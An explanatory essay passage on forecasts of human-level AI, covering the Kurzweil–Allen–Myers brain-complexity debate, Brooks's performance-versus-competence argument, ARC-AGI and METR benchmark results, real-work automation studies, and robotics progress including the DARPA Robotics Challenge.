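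Innovation Toronto reports that Allen also compared engineering a brain to a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine. Kurzweil called this sort of objection "scientist's pessimism". He thought that people struggling with the next problem in their field tend to lose sight of how quickly the whole field is moving. That may well explain why some experts are gloomy, but it doesn't show that they're wrong, and working scientists do know which problems they haven't solved.

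### The genome argument

In his most specific answer, Kurzweil took Allen to be saying that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique, and replied that this was impossible because the brain can't contain more design information than the genome does. The brain has around 100 trillion connections among roughly 100 billion neurons. Recording where each connection goes takes about five bytes, so a design that listed them individually would need hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome holds.

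Kurzweil had already given figures for this in a talk in August 2010. The human genome has three billion base pairs, which come to six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and he thought compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. About half of that concerns the brain, leaving 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code. He said a small genome can produce an enormous number of connections because the brain repeats the same patterns. He counted about a billion pattern-recognising modules in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and billions of repeated patterns in the cerebellum.

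The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked the calculation as soon as he read a press report of the talk. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he called the premise that the genome contains the brain's design "utterly false". He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools, with rules that make cells respond to their surroundings. The brain takes shape as billions of cells interact during development, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions.

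Myers used a protein called RHEB as an example. It has only 184 amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and by Kurzweil's arithmetic it would shrink to about 12 bytes of code. But you can't work out what it does from its sequence. Biologists learned its function by altering one protein at a time and measuring the effects on others. Myers predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to feed an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get a complete description of the protein's functions.

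Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He offered the genome only as evidence against people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He also corrected the press, which had reported his estimate for reverse-engineering the brain as one decade instead of two. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) noted that the two men therefore agreed that you can't reverse-engineer the brain by examining the genome. They still disagreed about whether the genome shows that the brain's design is simple.

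In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) takes the view that human-level software doesn't have to wait for an understanding of the brain. If a process starts with a small amount of information and later events add more, the initial amount doesn't limit how complex the result can be. For example, counting the transistors in an Intel processor won't tell you how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on it, and a perfect copy of the processor wouldn't include the games.

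Kurzweil had partly accepted this years earlier. In his reply to Lanier on Edge, he estimated that the data on the brain's connections alone amounted to a million times the information in the genome. He explained that the genome specifies processes that start with much randomness and then organise themselves as a person encounters the world. In 2011 he added that AI systems also gain information from experience. He could therefore answer Myers that the games come later, through learning, and that engineers need to supply only the processor.

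But the length of a set of instructions also depends on what carries them out. A recipe can be short because the cook already knows how to fry an onion. A living cell carries out the genome's instructions, inside a body and under the laws of chemistry, and a programmer has to replace whatever part of the cell, body and chemistry matters for thinking. Kurzweil could say that most of a cell's chemistry keeps the cell alive and has little to do with thought. That is plausible, but nobody knew in 2010 how much could be left out.

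Even if Kurzweil was right about the million lines, we can infer little from that about when anyone will write them. A random twenty-character password is very short but practically impossible to guess. The genome argument is a decent reply to the claim that the program must be too long for people ever to write, but Allen and Greaves were talking about how long it would take to discover what to write.

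### How would anyone measure progress?

AI Impacts thought the essay gave too little support for its claims about speed. Allen and Greaves said progress was slow and there was far to go, but others with at least as much expertise disagreed. Without comparable measures of how much brain science and AI have achieved, and how fast, nobody can tell whether slow progress will reach a distant goal by a particular year.

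The same criticism applies to Kurzweil. Myers complained in 2010 that Kurzweil gave no starting value for his exponential, with no measure of how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how quickly they were learning it. Myers wrote that a penny in a bank account also grows exponentially, but won't give him a million dollars in twenty years. Skepticblog added that Kurzweil's target, the brain's "basic functions", was so vague that he could claim to have reached it at almost any point.

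One measure of progress toward copying a brain is the number of neurons in the largest complete wiring map. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives the main figures. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers took more than ten years to map the 302 neurons of a tiny worm. A map of the fruit fly's brain, with 140,000 neurons, also took more than a decade and was finished in 2024. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. From the mid-1980s to 2024, the largest complete map grew about 460-fold, doubling roughly every four years. At that pace, a map of a mouse brain would follow in the early 2060s and one of a human brain, with around 86 billion neurons, after 2100.

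Two points are a weak basis for a trend, and better methods could bring those dates forward a lot. The Allen Institute, which Allen founded, has helped to develop some of these methods. Its *Learning the language of the brain* describes a project that mapped one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, recording both how the neurons connected and what they did. This provides some of the knowledge that Allen and Greaves said a wiring diagram would lack. In the institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain*, a former manager of the programme compares the result with the Human Genome Project and looks forward to mapping a whole brain. But a cubic millimetre is a very small part of a mouse brain, and Allen and Greaves's doubts about copying a human brain by 2045 look reasonable so far.

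### Building it without understanding it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came by the third route. Engineers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers and give it a passage of text with the next word hidden. The network outputs a probability for each possible word. A procedure then changes every number slightly to make the right word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Further training rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check. The engineers design the network and the procedure, but nobody writes down the rules of grammar or a theory of how people understand a sentence.

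The first artificial neural networks borrowed loosely from neuroscience, but that is far from the deep understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves said had to come first. In 2011, a commenter in the forum discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* suspected that once AI could infer that a tightrope walker must have good balance, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Today's models make that inference easily. Whether the commenter was right depends on how much else the models can do, but building models that make this inference didn't require a deep understanding of the brain.

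Protein folding is a similar case. Myers had listed it among the problems biologists would have to solve before anyone could simulate a brain from genetic data. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could, after training on shapes biologists had already worked out. It didn't explain how proteins fold. Myers's prediction for 2020 still held, because knowing a protein's shape is much less than knowing everything it does.

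None of this refutes the complexity brake as a claim about science. Understanding may well get harder as it goes deeper, and language models provide some new evidence that it does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces some of the steps by which one of the company's models reaches its answers. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they could see the model represent Texas before answering Austin. But they reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. Their understanding was this limited even though they could read every number in the model and rerun it as often as they liked, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

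Allen and Greaves inferred from the brake that human-level software was far off, by assuming that people have to understand an ability before they can build it. That assumption has failed for a large range of abilities, which engineers have produced by training systems that they still don't understand well. The premise that AI research was unlikely to improve quickly has also held up poorly since 2011.

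Allen and Greaves could reply that the abilities still missing are the ones that need real insight. That may be true, since training works best where there is plenty of data or an easy way to check an answer, and some of what people do offers neither. But anyone making this argument would now have to say which abilities these are and why training won't reach them, because machines have since acquired other abilities without anyone understanding how they work in people. Replacing understanding with data and computing power also makes progress in software depend partly on how long companies can keep buying more chips.

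In an interview quoted by Econlib (2005), Kurzweil said that people would first reach "a full understanding of the methods of the human brain". This would give AI researchers new techniques for building machines that matched people at the things people still did better, such as recognising patterns. Machines now recognise many kinds of pattern very well, although people still don't have that full understanding.

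If a human-level machine appears around 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date, but not because researchers reverse-engineered the brain. He would still deserve some credit, because cheap computing made it practical to train large networks, and he had said that a fairly short design could acquire most of its detail by learning. In his 2011 reply he also acknowledged that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. But he allowed a decade for the software because he expected brain science to supply the methods, so success by another route wouldn't show that his reasoning about that decade was sound. Similarly, if 2045 passes without a human-level machine, Allen and Greaves will have been right about the date, but the cause may be a shortage of data or money and have little to do with the complexity of the brain.

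## What successes in machine learning show about general intelligence

In the 2010s machines kept beating people at tasks that seemed to need intelligence, and popular writers took each victory as a sign that human-level AI was closer. Markoff reported that when AlphaGo won at Go in 2016, some people in Silicon Valley announced that genuine thinking machines would arrive soon.

Saying that a machine's victory brings general intelligence closer is a weak claim, since any progress does that, even if the goal is two centuries away. Supporting a date like 2029 requires a premise about how much the victory shows. One possible premise is that a machine that can do a task already has much of the general ability a person would use to do it. Another is that the method behind the victory will also produce the remaining abilities, given more data and computing power. The second premise can be true even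 if the first is false, but popular writers on both sides tended to conflate them.

### What Watson, the image classifier and AlphaGo did

IBM's engineers built Watson to play one quiz show, *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants hear a clue, often with a pun in it, and the first to press a buzzer may answer. Watson received each clue as text. It worked out what kind of answer was needed, searched about 200 million pages for candidates, and ran dozens of checks on each one, such as whether the dates fitted. The engineers had used thousands of old clues to find out how much weight to give each check. Watson combined the results into a confidence score and pressed the buzzer only if the score was high enough.

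Watson won easily, but it made some mistakes that no human champion would make. In the category "U.S. Cities" it answered "Toronto". The engineers had found that category titles are often a loose guide to the answer, so Watson gave them little weight. It also repeated a wrong answer that a rival had just given, because it had no way to hear the other contestants. It could not discuss any of the answers it got right.

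The University of Toronto program that won the 2012 image-recognition contest was a network with eight layers and about 60 million adjustable numbers. Its creators trained it on 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories, but did not specify which visual features it should use. Its early layers came to respond to edges and patches of colour, and its later layers to textures and parts of objects. On new photographs, the right category was missing from its five best guesses about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up.

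The network could only spread probability over those 1,000 categories, even if the photograph showed something else. Changes too small for a person to notice could also make it fail. In 2013 a group that included one of its creators made such changes to a picture of a school bus, and the network labelled it an ostrich.

Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, so DeepMind trained networks to narrow the search. One network learned from about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players. DeepMind then had it play against versions of itself and adjusted it to make the moves from games it won more probable. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo explored the moves that the first network rated highly and used the second to help judge the resulting positions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by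 four games to one, but it couldn't play anything except Go.

### Performance and competence

In a longer version of his essay on his website, Brooks (2017) lists seven errors behind mistaken predictions about AI. People overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. They treat future technology as magic, with no limits. They confuse performance with competence, let words with several meanings mislead them, and see exponential growth where there may be none. They picture Hollywood scenarios, in which one invention arrives in an otherwise unchanged world. Finally, they forget how slowly people replace old equipment.

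The error of confusing performance with competence bears most directly on the victories of the 2010s. Performance is doing a particular task, and competence is the general ability we would expect of a person who does it. We constantly infer competence from performance, and with people we are usually right. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us confident, sensible directions, we then ask her how to pay on the bus. Brooks points out that we also infer a lack of competence from failure. If an assistant in a hardware store sends us to the garden tools for an electrical fitting, we don't ask him where to find a bathroom fixture.

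Brooks's main example is a program that labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park". A person who said that could also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, whether it is edible, about how many people play at once, whether a three-month-old can play, and whether today's weather is suitable. Brooks wrote that the labelling programs of 2017 had "no chance" with these questions. They could only label more images, and they lacked such facts as what a person is, that people have ages, and that parks are usually outdoors.

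The inference works for people because someone who can name the game has normally seen people throw and catch things, and has also learned about bodies and weather from everyday experience. The program learned only which patterns in photographs go with which words, and that was enough to label the image correctly.

Words can hide the difference between what machines do and what people do. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called a word that carries many meanings a "suitcase word". Brooks's main example is "learning". People learn to use chopsticks, learn a tune and learn to write code in quite different ways. When people hear that a machine has learned something, they tend to imagine a person picking up a new subject. But in 2017 engineers had to prepare special data, and often a special program, for each new subject. Brooks made the same complaint about "playing" a game.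 A good human player can adapt to a small change in the rules, but AlphaGo and Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not.

He partly blamed researchers and their press offices. Researchers show that a program can do a small part of what people mean by "reason" or "understand", and the headline uses the word without qualification.

This describes those programs accurately. It also refutes the argument that AlphaGo must have had much of a person's general ability because only a very clever person could play Go so well. But it doesn't show how long it would take to build a program that could answer the Frisbee questions.

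### Do successes stop counting once people understand them?

At a conference in New York in 2009, Kurzweil listed things computers could do that critics had once said they couldn't. He added that people dismiss each achievement once they know how it works, because it is no longer mysterious. The New Atlantis (2009), whose reporter was otherwise unimpressed by the talk, called this a fair point against people who simply find machine intelligence hard to believe.

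People do tend to decide that a task doesn't require general intelligence once a machine can do it, but sometimes they have a good reason. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second, a method that doesn't help with most other tasks. Hofstadter's guess was reasonable, but it also made sense to drop it once people could see how the program won.

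A little arithmetic shows what a victory should do to a forecast. Suppose that in 2015 someone gave human-level AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within thirty years. Suppose they also thought a computer victory at Go in 2016 was one and a half times as probable if human-level AI was that near as if it was not. The victory multiplies their odds by 1.5, from 1:4 to 1.5:4, so their estimate should rise to about 27 per cent. If they then learn that AlphaGo's methods would have worked equally well either way, the multiplier is 1 and the estimate should go back to 20. (The numbers are only for illustration, and people disagreed about the multiplier.)

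Kurzweil's reply works less well against Brooks, who said in advance what would impress him, than against critics who never do. Besides raising the Frisbee questions, Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course.

### Narrow programs and general methods

Programs have since passed both of Brooks's tests. Chatbots that accept images can describe the photograph and answer all six Frisbee questions, with a weather forecast to help with the last. The original questions are now a poor test because Brooks's essay is online and companies train their models on text from the web, but chatbots can answer similar questions about a hammock or a tuba just as sensibly. Models can also write whole programs and find faults in code written by others.

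The systems of the 2010s were narrow, as Brooks said, but their methods were not necessarily limited to producing narrow systems. DeepMind gave an early sign of this in December 2017, a few months after his essay. Its program AlphaZero used a single learning method for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It began with only the rules of each game and learned by playing against itself. DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game, so the method was more general than any system it produced.

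Machine translation shows how much a simple method can achieve. Before the deep-learning boom, a graduate student in computer science explained in KQED's *Singularities Surround Us* that translation programs had begun to improve because researchers had stopped writing rules for turning Russian into English. Instead, they used many translated sentences to estimate how likely one word is to stand for another and how likely one English word is to follow another, and the program picked the most probable sequence. The student called this approach less ambitious than writing rules but far more successful, and thought the models were still too simple to capture every nuance.

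Large language models also predict words, using much more of the preceding text, and this turned out to be an unusually broad task. Some grasp of law or physics helps in predicting the next line of a contract or a worked physics problem. Engineers who train a network on enough varied text therefore don't need a custom program for each subject. In 2017 Brooks took the need for such custom programs to be a basic feature of machine learning.

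Researchers had to invent new network designs as well as add more data to the methods of 2012. Later they added reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a reward. AlphaGo's training had already combined the two main methods, imitating people first and then practising for a clear reward, and companies now train language models in a similar way. Much of the remaining disagreement about these methods is over how well they work where success is harder to define than winning at Go.

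### Tests that resist preparation

Language models have trained on so much text that a question that seems new to the person asking it may resemble thousands already answered online. François Chollet, a software engineer, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to avoid this problem. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers doesn't help much.

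In May 2025 OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0 per cent on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent, matching the previous best, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Models trained only to predict text still do badly even on the first, easier version. The gains came from models that also learn to write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

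In March 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released a third version made up of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must discover what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize compares the number of actions a player takes with the median for ordinary people who finished the same level. People can solve every game, but at launch every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

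One result from that time would have fit as an example in Brooks's essay. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6, using software that people had written by hand for a particular game, scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Someone who saw only the first score would have badly overestimated the system.

Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 per cent or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what information it keeps between turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the lower score for the Standard harness, which is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long sessions. With that harness,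 Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning effort setting, including "none".

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the higher figure seems at least as fair for comparing a model with a person, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Under that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even on games they could solve.

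The choice of harness had already caused a dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the result puzzled the company because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the model scored 38.3 per cent. That is nearly five times the official score, not three times as OpenAI's title suggests, so the company was probably comparing scores on a different set of games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but rules out software made specially for the test.

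Brooks's warning therefore applies to failures too. A person who did this badly at simple puzzle games would probably not be solving open problems in mathematics, but a machine's low score may reflect how the testers set it up. Taking the 7.8 per cent as a measure of general ability would mean applying the hardware-store inference to a machine.

There is also some evidence that training on similar puzzles inflates the scores. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that the model's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar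 puzzles, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

Even a perfect score would leave many questions about general intelligence unanswered. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the ARC games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. But a system that works out unfamiliar games in so few actions is hard to describe as narrow in the way AlphaGo was.

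### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how models cope with longer work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and ran models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve that gives the chance of success, P, on a task that takes a person time t:

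P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, because P is one half when t equals h. The horizon is shorter if the user wants more reliability. When β is 1, for example, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of h.

The best model in the 2025 paper had a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours.

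Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often engineers and businesspeople share the chart online, usually to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. This repeats the popular inference of the 2010s, but from a curve rather than a single victory. A four-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean that a model can do any four hours of a person's job. METR's researchers were careful about this from the start, writing in their 2025 summary that models couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote assistant.

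METR also began to run out of long tasks. In May 2026 it warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. That November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

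We would expect roughly this from training that works best when a program can check the answer. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. How much we can learn from the failed evaluations depends on how many human proposals the same staff would have accepted, but the comparison on philosophical arguments did have a human standard.

### Ordinary work

The best evidence that ability is still uneven comes from companies that have tried to use these systems in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, complete research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

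Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a new model's training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work which looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. So models aren't uniformly strong at coding either, although they do very well on coding tests.

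In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that the popular charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times longer. He adds that, at this success rate, OpenAI's agents improved much more slowly from June to October than those estimates imply.

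Part of the gap arises because the two sets of figures measure different things. METR's task lengths are based on how long generally skilled people take, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might work up to ten times faster. A full factor of ten would leave METR's figures three or four times too long for ordinary work, a difference of less than a year of progress if the doubling time is four months. The slow improvement at 80 per cent would matter more if it lasted, because models would then become able to do a task much sooner than they became reliable at it, but five months of data from one company can't show whether it will last.

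Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. That figure doesn't measure how much of the work was usable, since a chart can meet most of its requirements and still have the wrong numbers in it. In November, Hong tested newer versions of both models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

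Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks overstate machines' abilities. Test designers often calibrate difficulty against earlier models instead of people, prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and can't always stop companies from training for the test. Real work also requires finding out what the job involves. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint based on use of GPT-6.2 Astra, which he writes solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

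A person with such uneven abilities would be very strange, so our usual way of judging people still misleads us about machines. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, calls this "Jagged AGI". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer, and judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there.

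Mollick's standard is lower than the usual one in the singularity debate, which covers the full range of a person's intellectual tasks. Under the usual standard, the date when machines match people depends on the abilities that improve most slowly. A few of these can delay it for years while average scores keep rising. The trends that forecasters extrapolate come mostly from tasks that a computer can grade.

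## What progress in robotics shows

Tests that a computer can grade leave out nearly all physical work. A robot that walks through a door looks more like a rival to people than a program that labels photographs does. In the 2010s, popular articles presented better robots as a sign that machines would soon out-think us.

That inference combines three separate questions: whether a machine can think as well as a person, whether it can act in the physical world, and how fast such machines spread once one exists. The claim that human-level AI will arrive concerns only thinking. Kurzweil's test for it is a typed conversation, which requires no physical skill. Good's intelligence explosion also starts with intellectual work, although making better machines eventually takes factories as well as designs. The claim that the world will change beyond recognition depends on all three. A machine that only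 gives advice could change a lot, but people would still have to grow food and build houses.

Robots' clumsiness could still be evidence about thinking if movement is the hardest part of intelligence, or if a mind can't develop without a body.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Moravec, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Kurzweil later used, wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's shorter version: "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". People now call this Moravec's paradox.

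A program can solve an equation by applying a few exact rules to symbols that someone has typed in. But a robot picking up a cup has to find it among millions of brightness values from a camera, guess how heavy and slippery it is, and keep adjusting its grip. People do this without noticing. The usual explanation is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine how animals see and move, while algebra is too recent for evolution to have refined our skill at it.

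The paradox can support opposite conclusions about when human-level AI will arrive. If seeing and moving are the hard part, a robot that could tidy a kitchen would be a much stronger sign of human-level AI than a champion chess program, because relatively little work would remain. But the same premise suggests that AI has barely started, since robots are still clumsy.

Both conclusions rely on the paradox being a reliable guide to which problems are hard. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes this in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He says nobody has tested the paradox, and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Adding up a short bill is easy for people and computers alike, so nobody brings it up as an example. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation, and thinks the paradox has encouraged both alarm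 about superintelligent reasoning and false comfort about robotics.

*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* suggests that the pattern is an illusion caused by measuring difficulty on a human scale. On a scale for recognising objects where each point means ten times as much difficulty, people might find level 8 easy and level 9 hard. On a similar scale for handling symbols, they might find 3 items (level 0.5) easy and 30 items (level 1.5) very difficult. A computer at level 5 on both scales would look superhuman at algebra and hopeless at seeing.

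The numbers are only illustrative. If a machine's visual ability doubled every 1.7 years, as AI chip performance per dollar has recently, it would take about 17 years to get from level 5 to level 8 and would look hopeless for nearly all of that time. It would then cross the whole human range in less than six years. A robot's failure to match a toddler is therefore weak evidence of how many years of work remain.

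Within three years of the Toronto program's win, the best image-recognition programs had cut its error rate of 15 per cent to less than 4, slightly below that of a person who had practised on the same test. Machines therefore became good at one of the skills Moravec considered hard for them years before they could hold a sensible conversation, though movement took longer than image recognition.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

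The best-known public test of robots in that decade took place near Los Angeles in June 2015. DARPA, the American military's research agency, set up the contest after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, hoping for robots that could work where people couldn't safely go. According to DVIDS's *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), 23 teams competed for $3.5 million. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, get past rubble or rough ground, and climb stairs. It had to carry its own power supply, and DARPA deliberately made its link to the human operators unreliable.

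Three teams scored all eight points. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds, according to Defense One's *South Korean team wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2015). Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, said a person could do the eight tasks in five minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*. The KAIST robot could kneel and roll on wheels attached to its knees. The team's leader, Jun Ho Oh, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *How KAIST DRC-HUBO Won DARPA Robotics Challenge* that he added the wheels because walking on two legs was still too unstable.

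Most of the humanoid robots at the DARPA Robotics Challenge fell over, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' accounts of what went wrong. One robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by four centimetres. Even KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one used in practice. None of the robots held the stair rail or put a hand on a wall, partly because each new point of contact complicates the calculations for controlling a robot. An IEEE Spectrum video of the falls had 1.4 million views in a month.

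The successes were also easy to misread. Operators usually pointed out the valve or the door in the camera image. Many of the robots then worked out its exact position, and walking robots planned their own steps and kept their balance. No robot could act on an instruction such as "turn valve 204", as a person could. Atkeson and colleagues found that the operators were responsible for much of the good performance and many of the failures, and that operators in all of the top six teams made major errors. A perfect score was therefore the work of a robot and several people, and poor evidence of the robot's own competence. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, Pratt himself stressed that the robots' automation was still quite limited.

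Popular Science published *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* replied that viewers of the video couldn't see how far the robots had come since the trials of December 2013, when they relied on safety tethers and needed much more remote control.

A press report reprinted in Afflictor's *Humanoid Robots Are Not Yet At The Ready-For-Take-Off Point* compared this progress with DARPA's earlier races for driverless cars. In 2004 the best car covered 11.8 kilometres of a 240-kilometre route, and a year later five teams finished the course. The humanoids had improved much less in about eighteen months.

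### A Cambrian explosion?

The most influential case for rapid progress in robotics was Pratt's (2015) *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* Animals diversified quickly in the Cambrian explosion, about half a billion years ago, and one theory holds that the evolution of vision set it off. Pratt suggested that something similar might be about to happen to robots. Deep learning would give them vision, and "cloud robotics" would let them share what they learned over the Internet. More robots would then mean more experience for each robot to draw on, and hence better robots that more people would buy.

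In passages reprinted by the blog Afflictor, Pratt writes that it is hard to tell how soon the explosion might come. He considers the objection that chess programs beat every human player yet can't win at tic-tac-toe, which would suggest that robots too will improve only at well-defined tasks. He answers that deep learning, unlike a chess program, has few built-in rules about any one task, and that it had improved faster than experts expected. Some popular versions were less cautious, such as an MIT Sloan article that calls the explosion "unfolding" and gives machines that cook burgers to order as early examples.

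Schmoller (2015), in *Robotics someone who ran DARPA's Robotics Challenge looks ahead*, lists the eight trends behind Pratt's forecast. Pratt calls the five trends in computing, data storage and communications exponential. He claims only "improvements" in the other three, which are design and manufacturing tools, energy storage and the power efficiency of electronics. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect progress in robots' brains than in their bodies.

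The cycle is also hard to start, because robots have to be useful enough to sell before there are many of them to learn from. Language models could learn from text already online, but nobody had a comparable collection of recordings of how hard to grip things or how to move. Carmakers could get around this because a car is useful with a person driving it and can record camera footage at the same time.

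Pratt was right about general learning methods. Google DeepMind's RT-2, announced in 2023, began as a model trained on images and text from the web. Engineers then trained it on recordings of a robot's movements, written as strings of numbers that the model could produce just as it produced words. When someone asked for the extinct animal, the robot picked up a toy dinosaur, although the model had learned nothing about extinction from the recordings. But it didn't learn any new movements from the web data.

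In this case better AI led to a better robot. If that is the usual order, impressive robots will tend to appear after the advances in AI that make them possible, so they will be a poor early warning of human-level AI.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Some people think a machine can't learn to think well unless it can also sense and act. If they are right, progress towards human-level AI is limited by progress in robotics. Arikha makes the stronger claim that thinking depends on a living body and its emotions, so even an excellent robot would not be enough.

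At MIT in the late 1980s, Brooks built robots on the view that researchers should begin with machines that get around in real surroundings and add more complicated abilities later, roughly as evolution had done. His six-legged robot Genghis walked without a central plan. Simple control programs linked its sensors to its leg motors, and more complicated programs could override the simple ones.

In 2017 Brooks still described AGI as building agents that "operate much like beings in the world". By that description, a chatbot isn't AGI, however well it reasons, and a shortage of good robots would be enough to mean that AGI hadn't arrived. Someone who uses the term only for intellectual tasks could agree with his assessment of every existing machine and still expect AGI sooner.

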